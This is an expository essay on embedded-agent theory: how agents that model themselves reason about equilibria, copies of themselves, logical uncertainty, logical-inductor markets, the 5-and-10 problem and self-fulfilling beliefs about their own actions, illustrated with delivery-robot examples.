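Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is never a Nash equilibrium, because either player could gain by defecting while the other cooperated. Meulemans and colleagues define a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs give correct probabilities for what happens. Beliefs about actions that nobody takes can be wrong.

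In an ε-version of this equilibrium, the probability an agent predicts for any event may differ from the true probability by up to ε. The main convergence result concerns infinitely repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see all past actions. If every agent's mixture has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for every ε there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents are in such an equilibrium for the rest of the game. This adapts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to agents whose actions can be evidence about one another.

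Meulemans and colleagues analyze a case where two identical agents don't know that they are identical. Each assigns prior probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other as an independent draw from a class of policies. The agents care only about the current round, and their payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, an agent that has seen only mutual defection cooperates once it believes the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

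Both agents have the same prior and break ties the same way, so they always choose alike. The copy hypothesis predicts this with certainty. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds of a copy are

α : (1 − α) × m(k),

where m(k) is the prior probability that an independently drawn policy would have defected in all k rounds. Suppose that 5% of policies always defect against a defector, while half of the others cooperate in the first round, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. With α = 0.1, the odds are still below even after three rounds, but after four they are 0.1 to 0.098. The agents therefore defect four times and then cooperate forever. With α = 0.04, the odds never reach even, and the agents always defect.

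Both results are subjective embedded equilibria, so the convergence theorem doesn't predict cooperation. Whether the agents cooperate depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on the grounds that a universe with two copies of the same agent is simpler to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

They also define a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which the agents agree on how the others' behaviour would differ if one of them acted differently. Agents approach this equilibrium if they all have the same mixture. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium if the copies all assume that they act alike.

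The theory constrains behaviour much less when agents see only part of what happens and must learn their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies, in any environment, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. Two robots could block the same doorway forever, each so convinced that moving would be disastrous that it never tests the belief. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian agents, such as the two players who stuck to poor strategies in matching pennies.

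In this broader setting, an ordinary agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy if it includes the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. This hypothesis is wrong about the causes, since the other agent chooses for itself, but it leads to the same behaviour as the embedded agent's reasoning. The ordinary agent believes that its action makes the other cooperate, while the embedded agent treats its action as evidence that its copy is cooperating.

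### Wyeth's evidential agent

In July 2025, a few months before Meulemans and colleagues' paper, Wyeth proposed a similar agent called self-reflective AIXI. It applies a Solomonoff-type mixture to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, using a reflective oracle so that the mixture includes the agent. For each available action, it calculates the expected future reward given that it takes the action and then behaves as the mixture predicts. It is an evidential agent that plans only one step ahead.

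Wyeth prefers this to full planning because the agent doesn't have to assume that it will control its later actions. In one of his examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, planning to behave properly inside. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that it tends to misbehave there and stay out.

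Its estimates converge to the true values if the environment, its policy and the interference all belong to the oracle's class, and if every action always keeps some minimum chance of occurring. Wyeth acknowledges that this last condition provides exploration, since the interference makes the agent try actions it would not have chosen. The agent also can't compensate for some faults. If damage always swaps left and right, the agent still outputs "left" to go left, whereas the modified AIXI that recomputes its past choices would learn to output "right".

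Wyeth also questions how much Self-AIXI differs from an agent with a joint model. He argues that when both use mixtures from the reflective class, the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI's environment mixture can include a hypothesis that links the second robot's behaviour to the first robot's past actions, so Self-AIXI can eventually learn what the joint model learns. The joint model can likewise learn that the agent and its environment are unrelated. Meulemans and colleagues are right that the two agents start with different beliefs, but by Wyeth's argument this affects how quickly they learn a connection more than whether they can learn it. Different prior weights can still matter a great deal in a short interaction, or when the agent never tries the action in question.

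Self-reflective AIXI faces the same problem as the swimmer who won't jump. Wyeth tried to prove that self-trust would solve it. He claimed that if the agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − δ to being in the true environment and following its own policy, for small enough δ, its policy is close to optimal. He later noted that the proof fails because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

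The island shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is an evidential agent that stays on the shore. When it considers jumping, it conditions on an action that this hypothesis rules out. This leaves only the other 1% of its beliefs, and if most of those predict that it would sink, it stays on the shore. The agent is right to trust its own policy, but that trust doesn't help it predict what it would do after jumping.

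An agent that planned every step, as AIXI does, would jump because it would assume that it was going to swim. But it would also keep returning to the radioactive room, because it would assume that it was going to act as planned there too. Wyeth concludes that there seem to be inherent trade-offs between trusting one's future choices and learning that something can interfere with them.

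## Describing agent and world with one short theory

Each of an embedded agent's hypotheses has to describe both the agent and its environment, and a detailed description of the agent could be very long. The agent might avoid much of this length by finding one short theory that accounts for both its actions and its percepts, instead of storing a copy of itself and a separate model of the world. Physicists do something similar when they apply the same laws to a telescope and to the stars. This strategy has no established name, but "theory-based compression" describes it.

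Suppose two delivery robots run the same software, which takes 1,000 bits to describe. A hypothesis that describes each robot separately needs 2,000 bits. A hypothesis that describes the software once and adds a 20-bit pointer to the second robot needs 1,020. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight under a Solomonoff prior, so the shared description gets 2^980, or about 10^295, times as much weight. It also lowers the limit on total prediction error from about 1,386 nats to 707.

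The robots don't have to be identical. If the second one has an older map that takes 100 bits to describe, the shared description grows to 1,120 bits. It is still the shorter one as long as the differences take fewer than 980 bits.

Even with this enormous factor, the first robot needs experience to become almost certain that the second is a copy. The factor compares the copy with one particular robot of equal complexity, and there are many other possible robots, some very simple. Their weights can add up to nearly 1, while the copy has a weight of about 2^-20, so together they may outweigh it by up to a million to one. If the alternatives would match the first robot's left and right turns half the time, each match doubles the odds of a copy, and about 20 matches make the odds even. If the first robot had to describe the second from scratch, it would need about 1,000 matches.

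### A link in every Solomonoff prior

Meulemans and colleagues explain informally that, under a Solomonoff prior, the strength in bits of the link between an agent's policy and its environment is roughly

K(policy) + K(environment) − K(universe),

plus a constant that depends only on the prior. K is the length of the shortest program for each. For the first robot, the second is part of the environment. Leaving out the rest of the building, the link is 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,020, or 980 bits.

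They then prove that every Solomonoff prior over universes contains such links, and that for any number of bits, some policy and some environment have a link stronger than that. The proof requires only that the agent has at least two possible actions and two possible percepts. It follows that no Solomonoff prior over universes splits into independent priors over policies and environments.

The proof uses specially designed universes in which the policy and the environment share a long calculation. Meulemans and colleagues extend it to programs with gaps that other programs can fill. For example, a delivery robot and a lift controller might be different programs that use the same route-planning routine. Such pairs of programs can also have links of any strength, provided that infinitely many universes share a routine like this and that the behaviour of each complete program reveals what the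 routine does. A lift controller that ran the routine but didn't use its output would fail the second condition.

The theorem is about the prior, so it doesn't show that a particular agent's surroundings resemble the agent. Even a strong link in the prior may not improve predictions. Different weightings of the same hypotheses can average to identical forecasts, and Meulemans and colleagues report cases in which a strongly linked prior makes exactly the same predictions as an unlinked one. In those cases, the weights matter only to an agent that uses them individually, such as one that explores by Thompson sampling.

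A link between agent and world can also discourage exploration. Suppose the first robot believes that robots which take the short corridor mostly work in buildings where every reward is low. When it considers taking that corridor, it expects lower rewards, so it stays away and never tests the belief. Ordinary Bayesian agents can fall into similar traps, but an embedded agent can also treat its own departure from habit as evidence that its whole universe is worse than it thought.

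### Length depends on the language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A Solomonoff prior fixes the language through its reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, objects that the theory of Meulemans and colleagues inherits this dependence from AIXI, since changing the machine can change which hypotheses count as simple.

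The standard reply is that any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first receives a translator. The translator has a fixed length, so changing machines adds at most a constant to the length of any description. But the constant may be large. Suppose a second language has no convenient way to reuse a piece of text, and a translator from the first language takes 1,500 bits. The shared description of the two robots, together with the translator, then takes 2,520 bits, more than the 2,000 for separate descriptions. For robots that take 10,000 bits each, however, the shared description is again shorter, at 11,520 bits with the translator compared with 20,000 for separate descriptions.

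The theorem about links holds for every reference machine and every encoding of programs, so Bennett's objection doesn't affect its conclusion that some policies and environments have strong links. The objection does matter for which ones have them, and for how much experience an agent needs to overcome a misleading prior. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced an arbitrary choice of prior with an arbitrary choice of machine. The choice of machine can also affect behaviour. They use a suitably chosen machine to prove that an agent which plans only a few steps ahead may never learn to act well.

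Bennett prefers to choose hypotheses by "weakness", the number of more detailed statements compatible with a hypothesis. A weak hypothesis rules out as little as possible beyond what the data require. In randomly generated toy worlds, Bennett compared a learner that picked the weakest rule that fitted its training data with one that picked the shortest. They chose different rules in about 31% of tasks. When all extensions of a task were equally likely, the weakest rule was always the best choice, while the shortest lost 13 bits on average, equivalent to odds about 8,000 times worse. When some extensions were likelier than others, the weakest rule was best in 92% of cases and the shortest in 70%.

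The result for equally likely extensions follows from a theorem, so it is not independent evidence for weakness. Bennett measures weakness by counting a statement's possible extensions within a vocabulary that he treats as fixed for each agent. Weakness therefore depends on which statements the agent can make, though not on how many bits encode them. Suppose a robot's vocabulary has names for five chargers and two lifts. "Stay near a charger" then has more possible extensions than "stay near a lift". If an engineer adds names for eight more lifts, "stay near a lift" has more.

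Bennett also shows that if an agent could do better by treating events it caused differently from identical events it merely observed, it can do so only if its memory records which events it caused. This applies to any shared theory of agent and world. The predictor in the prize-and-frog game failed because it treated its own choice of box as an expert's. A short theory that covers both the agent and the expert could make the same mistake if it left out this record.

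### Why a compressor might represent itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also connects compression with self-modelling, but his argument concerns what an agent stores rather than its prior. His *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) starts from the agent's lifelong record of data, on which everything it will ever know about itself is based. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he points out that the agent is the one thing involved in all of its actions and sensory inputs. An internal symbol for the agent would therefore help encode the whole record efficiently.

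Suppose the delivery robot's arm appears in 10,000 camera images and takes 200 bits to describe. Describing it afresh in every image takes 2 million bits. Describing it once and using a 10-bit reference in each image takes 100,200 bits. This saving gives the robot a reason to represent its body, and an ordinary world model can already include that representation.

The same reasoning applies to the robot's policy if the record contains its actions. Storing 10,000 left and right turns takes 10,000 bits without a rule to predict them. With a 300-bit rule that correctly predicts 90% of the turns, recording the exceptions takes about 4,690 bits, for a total of about 4,990. A world model that takes each action as given doesn't encode the actions, so the rule saves it no bits.

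Schmidhuber adds that one could call the agent self-aware or conscious whenever this symbol is active. The saving in bits doesn't establish this much stronger claim, because a symbol for the robot could shorten the record in the same way as a symbol for a door.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, reaches a similar conclusion about animals in *Intuitive Self-Models*. He describes the brain as running a learning algorithm that builds models to predict incoming data. Some represent trucks, shoes and birds, and others represent the brain's own algorithm. These self-models include ingredients such as awareness, deliberate action and a sense of will. Byrnes expects any system to have an incentive to form self-models if it combines general predictive learning with control over its own actions or attention.

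An algorithm that predicts sensory data may need to model the brain's thoughts because thoughts often come before actions, which change what the senses receive. For example, someone who is thinking about coffee is likely to see the kitchen soon. The algorithm would have much less reason to model thoughts that never affect later data.

*Marti-5* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of a "self in the world", adds the condition that an agent can build a usable self-model only if its own state is observable in its sensory input. A robot that received only corridor images, without battery readings or a record of its motor commands, would have little data from which to learn what it influences. The condition also applies to Schmidhuber's argument, since an agent can't compress data it never receives.

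These arguments give a reason for self-models to form, but Byrnes accepts that they don't guarantee a learner will find one. A compact self-model may also misrepresent the mechanism it describes. Byrnes gives the example of a well-known animation in which a flat, changing silhouette looks like a dancer turning in three dimensions. The brain's model of a turning dancer summarises the changing pixels well, although nothing on the screen is turning. Similarly, an agent might usefully predict its behaviour with a model of a single "self" that makes decisions, even if its software contains no such part.

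### Theories that leave questions open

A program in a Solomonoff mixture has to generate the data, or at least assign them probabilities, but a theory can be less specific. The sentence "the two robots always turn the same way" doesn't determine which way either robot will turn, but anyone who has seen one robot turn can use it to predict the other's turn. A program that captured this regularity would also have to generate the turns.

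Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) proposes a prior over theories in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. The prior is defined by a random process that draws sentences, with short ones more likely, and keeps each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. A statement's prior probability is the chance that the resulting theory includes it. Such theories can describe processes that no program can compute. This helps with self-modelling because the choices of an ideal agent such as AIXI are generally uncomputable.

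A program can only approximate the prior, because no program can decide in general whether a set of first-order sentences is consistent. It can remove a sentence when it finds a contradiction, but it may never establish that no contradictions remain. The random drawing also settles every question eventually. If the theory starts with the sentence about the two robots, later random sentences determine which way the robots turn, and the agent ends up with a single probability for each turn.

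Infra-Bayesianism, the framework Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows a hypothesis to leave such questions open. In her interview on AXRP, Kosoy explains that each hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, one that also contains all averages of its members. For a single event, the set could be all probabilities from 0.3 to 0.45. For an endless sequence of bits, a hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero. It contains every distribution for which this holds, so the odd-numbered bits can follow any pattern, including one that no program could compute.

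Averaging all the distributions in the set would give a definite prediction about the odd-numbered bits, and an agent can only work with averages simple enough for it to compute. In Kosoy's view, a Bayesian agent is therefore certain, often wrongly, that the world is computationally simple. An infra-Bayesian agent instead gives prior weights to whole sets of distributions. If one of these sets contains the true process, the agent can learn the regularity that defines the set without modeling the rest of the process.

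This lets an agent that is too complex for its own hypothesis class describe part of itself. The delivery robot could use the hypothesis "with a battery below 10%, the robot goes to the charger", which leaves every other decision open. The robot would learn something true about itself without having to fit its complete planner inside the hypothesis.

An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the action whose lowest expected reward under its hypotheses is highest. Suppose the short corridor is clear with a probability somewhere from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on how the other robots respond to what they expect this one to do. The robot earns 10 points there if the corridor is clear and 4 otherwise, so the corridor's expected value is between 7.6 and 9.4. The long corridor is worth 8. The robot takes the long corridor because 8 is more than 7.6. If the true probability is 0.9, it earns 1.4 fewer points per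 trip than it could expect from the short corridor.

Updating these sets is harder than updating ordinary probabilities. Suppose a parcel is at dock A with probability 1/3 and otherwise at B or C, in unknown proportions. The robot will learn whether the parcel is at C and, if it is, can certainly collect it. If it isn't, the robot has time to visit only A or B. Before the robot learns anything, planning to visit B gives it a 2/3 chance of collecting the parcel, however the probability is split between B and C. Planning to visit A guarantees only a 1/3 chance, so the robot plans to visit B.

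The robot then learns that the parcel isn't at C. If it updates each distribution in the set separately, the probability of A ranges from 1/3 to 1, and that of B from 0 to 2/3. A now has the better worst case, so the robot abandons its plan. If it had predicted its own action from the plan, it would have been wrong, even though nothing interfered with it and the news was one of the two cases it had planned for. Kosoy says that she and Appel introduced more general objects than sets of distributions to avoid this inconsistency.

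Kosoy also claims that infra-Bayesianism solves a large class of problems in which something predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in the first of two boxes only if it expects the agent not to take the second, which holds $1,000. Agents that take only the first box get $1 million, while those that take both get $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Kosoy says her framework recommends taking only the first. The agent doesn't have to simulate the predictor, so it can represent the link between prediction and choice without a complete model of either.

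### Short theories that take too long to evaluate

A short description can still be useless for prediction. Suppose the delivery robot turns left if the 10^30th decimal digit of π is even, and right otherwise. This rule fits in one sentence, but no existing computer could find the digit before the robot had to turn. The rule "turn whichever way a complete simulation of this robot turns" is just as short, but evaluating it would never end.

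Theory-based compression therefore shortens the description but doesn't remove the regress. In the two-robot example, the pointer reduces the description to 1,020 bits, but the first robot still has to work out what the software will do. If the software begins by predicting the other robot, the regress returns, however short the description is. Compression doesn't help with a contrary agent either, since the rule "do the opposite of the forecast" is even shorter.

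Partial theories sometimes avoid the problem, as the low-battery rule does. The sentence "both robots turn the same way" also takes almost no calculation, but the first robot can use it only after observing the second robot's turn or predicting its own.

An agent could also consider how much computation a theory needs when choosing between theories. Ruffini (2026), in *The Agentic Compressor*, proposes an agent that plans changes to its own model, such as merging two submodels into a more general one. It would score each change by how much it shortens the model and the data left unexplained, minus a penalty for the computation required. This would favour a rough rule about the robot's habits over an exact theory that takes years to evaluate. But the agent can't always estimate the computation in advance, because of Turing's result about programs that may never finish. Ruffini says the full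 design has not yet been realised.

Trained neural networks avoid an endless calculation in another way. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could be a practical counterpart to their idealised predictor if it learned from records of agents that predict one another. Such a network always returns a prediction because it doesn't simulate the agents' predictions of each other. The prediction may be wrong, and the network can then reason explicitly through a few levels of mutual prediction, which adds computation but no new information about the world.

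## Logical inductors and actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

Ordinary probability theory can't represent logical uncertainty, such as an agent's doubt about what its own code will output. For example, if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so a perfect Bayesian has to be equally sure of both. But an agent that hasn't calculated the digit should give 7 a probability of about 1/10. A robot that hasn't finished planning should likewise be uncertain about its next turn.

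*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and improves them over time. Unlike a reflective oracle, the algorithm can run on an ordinary computer.

### A market in statements

The algorithm works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the probability that the algorithm assigns to the statement on that day. A separate process, such as a program that searches for proofs, publishes more proven statements every day.

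Traders are programs that trade on mistakes in the prices. A trader's computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day it issues orders to buy and sell, which may depend on all prices through that day. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements that is consistent with the proofs published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, meaning that it can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

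Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day gains 50 cents a day once the proof appears, so this market is not a logical inductor. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of two statements is true, but no proof of either one alone. A trader that buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays $5 for holdings worth at least $10. A logical inductor's prices for related statements must therefore become consistent over time, even for statements that no proof will ever settle.

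To set the prices for day n, the algorithm combines the first n traders on a list into one large trader, with limits on what each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so its total gain over all days is at most $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem ensures that such prices exist. The algorithm only needs an approximate solution, so it can find one by trying lists of fractions as prices.

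A trader only has to detect one kind of mistake. It doesn't have to predict the market or the world, and its orders can refer to a price without calculating it. Kosoy's argument that an agent is too complex for its own hypotheses may therefore not apply here, even though the whole market needs far more computation than any one of its traders.

This also lets the market learn patterns long before proofs are available. Suppose the delivery robot's planner always outputs "left", "right" or "straight on", but takes years to run on a large map. Nobody can prove the general rule, although running the planner on any one map proves that case. By day n, the market learns to assign a probability close to 1 to the planner giving one of the three answers on map n, however long the run would take. If the planner instead starts by fully simulating itself, the market learns to assign a probability close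 to 0 to the run ending within any time limit that a program can calculate.

### Prices that refer to prices

The market can learn what it currently believes. Let φₙ be the statement that the planner turns left on map n, and let Pₙ(φₙ) be its price on day n. For any lower and upper bounds aₙ and bₙ that a fast program can calculate from the prices, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

if aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ,

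where the margin δₙ and the error εₙ both shrink to zero. If the price lies clearly outside the bounds, the market gives the statement in quotation marks a probability below εₙ. For example, if φₙ costs 70 cents every day, the market becomes nearly certain that its price is between 60 and 80 cents. The theorem covers any sequence of statements that a fast program can write out. It doesn't guarantee a correct belief about a single statement on a particular day, because the market may not have learned the pattern yet.

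A statement can be true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents. At 60 cents the statement is true, so a buyer gains 40 cents. At 80 cents or more it is false, so someone who sells at 90 cents gains 90 cents. No price matches the statement's truth value, much as no forecast of "left" or "right" could match the contrary robot's turn.

A trader that bought one share at any price below 80 cents, and otherwise sold one, would never stop trading at any price. The definition of a trader excludes this, because orders have to change continuously with the prices. A permitted trader could order

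100 × (0.8 − price)

shares, up to a maximum of one share either way. It buys a full share at 79 cents or less, sells one at 81 cents or more, and does nothing at 80. Traders in effect see prices with limited precision.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if each day's statement is true exactly when its price is below p, the price tends to p. With p = 0.8, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on. As far as any trader can detect, it must be slightly below 80 cents about 80% of the time. If it were below 80 cents on 90% of days, a trader could gain about 10 cents per share by buying every day. A reflective oracle answers a similar question at random. The market is deterministic, but the last digits of its prices are unpredictable enough to have the same effect.

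If the contrary robot turns left exactly when the market's price for a left turn is below 50 cents, that price tends to 50 cents. A price near 50 cents is well calibrated but doesn't help predict any particular turn. However, someone who could calculate the exact price in advance would know which way the robot would turn.

The market also comes to trust its later beliefs. Its probability for a statement today approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to have on a later day, so it can't predict whether the price will rise or fall. Roughly, given that its later probability for a statement will be above 95%, its probability today is already at least 95%. Garrabrant and colleagues make an exception for paradoxes by using a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price next week is below 50 cents. Given that next week's price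 is at least 50 cents, the statement is false, so the market gives it a probability near zero, even though its later probability will be at least 50%.

The same approach partly overcomes the obstacle that Popper drew from Gödel's theorem. A market based on arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent. But for any function f that a program can calculate, it becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer.

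### Guarantees without a deadline

These guarantees concern the long run, and no program can calculate in general how long that is. Suppose a program could give, for every provable statement and any chosen level below $1, a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. The price of an unprovable statement has a limit below $1, so for some level it would fall below that level after the given day. Someone could then test any statement by searching for a proof and for such a low price at the same time. One of the searches would always succeed and show whether the statement is provable, but no program can determine this for every statement.

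The algorithm is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues present it, like Solomonoff's theory, as an ideal to learn from rather than a practical method. It has no way to prioritize questions either, so a robot that needs to know by noon what its planner will decide can't make the market work on that question first.

The market also does not choose actions. Its statements need not be mathematical. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some could describe the pixels in a camera image, so a single market could predict both a robot's percepts and its planner's output. To turn the market into an agent, a designer might use it to estimate the expected reward given each possible action, then have the robot take the action with the highest estimate. But if the robot runs a deterministic program on a known input, its output is a logical fact, and every other action is logically impossible.

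Mathematicians face a similar problem when they ask what would follow if a theorem were false. In 1993 they could sensibly discuss what would be true if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, any conclusion can be derived from the assumption that it is false. A logical inductor may have reasonable beliefs about such cases before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues found no guarantee that it does.

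### The 5-and-10 problem

The trouble this can cause is easiest to see in an agent that relies on proofs. The agent can take either a $5 or a $10 bill. It knows its own code, searches for a proof of what each choice would earn, and takes the bill with the higher proven payoff. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

In logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. If the agent takes the $5, both halves of P are therefore true, the second simply because the agent doesn't take the $10. Suppose that the agent's search would act on a proof of P as soon as it found one. The argument then runs as follows:

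1. If there is a proof of P, the agent takes the $5.
2. If the agent takes the $5, P is true.
3. The agent can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a theory with enough arithmetic that proves this sentence also proves P.

So a proof of P exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5. Its logic is valid, but it has treated a statement that is true only because of its choice as a reason for that choice. Demski and Garrabrant call such a statement a spurious counterfactual. They add that considering only short proofs wouldn't help, because spurious proofs can be short too and hardly get longer when the world is harder to predict.

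*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a remedy in which the agent defies any proof of what it will do. If it finds a proof that it takes the $5, it takes the $10. A reliable proof system can't contain such a proof, since the agent would make it false. The remedy uses the contrary robot's behaviour as a safeguard, but it works by making the agent unable to prove what it will do.

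Using probabilities instead of proofs doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it will take the $5. It also believes that it would reach for the $10 only because of a fault, and that the fault would make it drop the bill nine times out of ten. It therefore expects only $1 from taking the $10, so it takes the $5. This confirms its belief that it would take the $5 but doesn't test its belief about the $10.

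The agent could occasionally try each action at random. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. Otherwise it may learn what happens when it experiments without learning what would happen if it chose the same action deliberately. They suggest that the agent should take a different action whenever it becomes too sure which action it will take.

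### Whether a deliberating agent should predict its choice

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by not giving the agent probabilities for its own actions. In 1977 Wolfgang Spohn wrote that almost anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) bases its argument on bets. Suppose the delivery robot values the short corridor at 8.2 points and the long one at 8. Someone offers it a bet that pays 1 point if it takes the short corridor. At a price of 0.99, taking the bet and the short corridor is worth 8.21 points, more than any other combination. This combination is the best at every price below 1, so the robot's fair price for the bet is 1.

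If fair prices measure probabilities, the robot is certain that it will take the short corridor. But then it can't regard the long one as a real possibility, so it has nothing to choose between. Levi concludes that a theory of rational choice is of no use to an agent that calculates expected values using probabilities for its own options. He claims only that such probabilities are useless for deliberation, not that having them is contradictory.

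In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz rejects this argument's conclusion. When a bet influences the event it is about, the price an agent would pay no longer measures its probability for that event, but the agent may still have one. In the example, the robot would pay up to 1 point for the bet even if it slightly preferred the short corridor. The price shows which corridor the robot prefers and that it controls the choice, but not how sure it was before the offer. Levi replies that a bet considered separately from the choice belongs to a different situation, in which the agent isn't deliberating. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), by Alan Hájek, goes further and proposes several uses for such probabilities.

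James Joyce, another critic of Levi, argues that an agent needs beliefs about its own decisions because these beliefs help to cause its actions. The beliefs thereby make themselves true, though they don't justify the actions. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think the disagreement is largely about words, since others use "intention" for what Joyce calls a belief about one's own action. Joyce also accepts that a rational agent that is still deciding may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price see this as essentially the principle that Levi's side was defending.

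Their example of a phone assistant shows that the existence of these probabilities settles little. If a person carries an assistant that estimates what its owner will do, the two together have a probability for the owner's present choice, even if the owner alone has none. Engineers can build an artificial agent the same way, with one component that predicts the choice and another that makes it. The important question is whether the component that chooses relies on the prediction, because that reliance is why the agent with the two bills goes wrong.

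The dispute also concerns only the present choice. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whose betting model underlies the argument, accepted that people can wonder whether they will continue a course of action if they view their future self from the outside. Self-AIXI also treats present and future actions differently, calculating its current action but predicting its later ones.

### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

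Joyce's claim that beliefs about one's own actions make themselves true suggests a different design. One could reverse the paradoxical statement so that it is true exactly when its price is above 80 cents. A price near $1 and a price near zero would then both be correct. As with the forecasts of a bank run, accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other, but an agent's goals might.

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, makes this choice the whole of acting. Abram Demski developed it with Scott Garrabrant and others. The agent starts with a function b that takes any set of probabilities p and gives the probabilities that would hold if the agent believed p. FixDT requires

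b(p) = p,

and, among all p that satisfy this, picks the one with the highest expected reward. If beliefs have no effect on the world, b gives the same answer for every p, and there is nothing to choose.

Suppose engineers connect the delivery robot's wheels directly to its belief. If it believes with probability p that it will take the short corridor, it takes it with probability

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

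The consistent beliefs are 0, 1/2 and 1, with expected values of 8, 8.1 and 8.2 points. The robot chooses to believe 1, and its wheels respond by making that belief true. The designer doesn't have to list the robot's actions in advance, because an action is any part of the world that responds to the robot's beliefs.

The difficulty is that the robot has to learn how the world responds. At a belief of 0.9, it takes the short corridor about 97% of the time, so experience favours hypotheses that push the belief up towards 1. A belief of 0.6 leads to the short corridor about 65% of the time, so experience pushes beliefs near 1/2 away from it. The robot can therefore learn to rely on 0 and 1, which attract nearby beliefs, but not on 1/2. With different wiring, beliefs might move towards 1/2 and away from 0 and 1, and the robot could learn only to choose at random.

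Even an attracting belief can stay hidden. Suppose the robot gives equal weight to the true function b and to a false hypothesis that the real probability is always half of what it believes. The average of the two is

0.5 × (3p² − 2p³) + 0.5 × (p/2),

and this equals p only at p = 0. The robot therefore believes that it will take the long corridor, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the false one loses no weight. As in the 5-and-10 problem, a false belief about an action prevents the action that would correct it.

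One reply to Demski is that attracting beliefs may be enough. An agent might watch two switches, one that follows its beliefs and one that behaves like a fair coin. If the first switch keeps landing where the agent expects and the second doesn't, the agent can work out which one it controls. This is only a sketch of a proof, and it doesn't help if the best outcome depends on a belief that nearby beliefs move away from.

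### Goals as beliefs

Active inference, a theory of the brain, also treats actions as predictions. According to this theory, the brain continually predicts what the senses will report, and some of these predictions control the muscles. A person's arm moves because the brain predicts that it will, and the nervous system makes the prediction true. A goal is a prediction to which the brain assigns an artificially high probability.

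Raising the probability of good outcomes in this way can turn them into attracting beliefs, which would help with FixDT's learning problem. Demski objects that the resulting numbers are no longer honest probabilities. He imagines a news network that lowers its forecasts of bank runs by 10% to keep its viewers calm. Once the viewers notice, they add the 10% back.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives an example that makes the cost clearer. A runner has a 0.36 chance of winning a race next month after training and a 0.04 chance without training. The runner expects to train with probability 0.25, so the overall chance of winning is

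0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12.

Now suppose the runner adopts winning as a goal by raising this belief to 0.28. If the first two numbers stay the same, the probability t of training has to satisfy

0.36t + 0.04(1 − t) = 0.28,

which gives t = 0.75. The belief about training is self-fulfilling, so the runner becomes three times as likely to train.

This is an improvement, but a runner who cares only about winning should be certain to train. The 0.75 comes from the arbitrary choice of 0.28 as the target. A target of 0.36 would have made training certain, but the runner would have to solve the decision problem first to know that. Training can't reach a higher target, such as 0.5, so the runner could make the beliefs consistent only by exaggerating the chance of winning. This error could spread to other beliefs.

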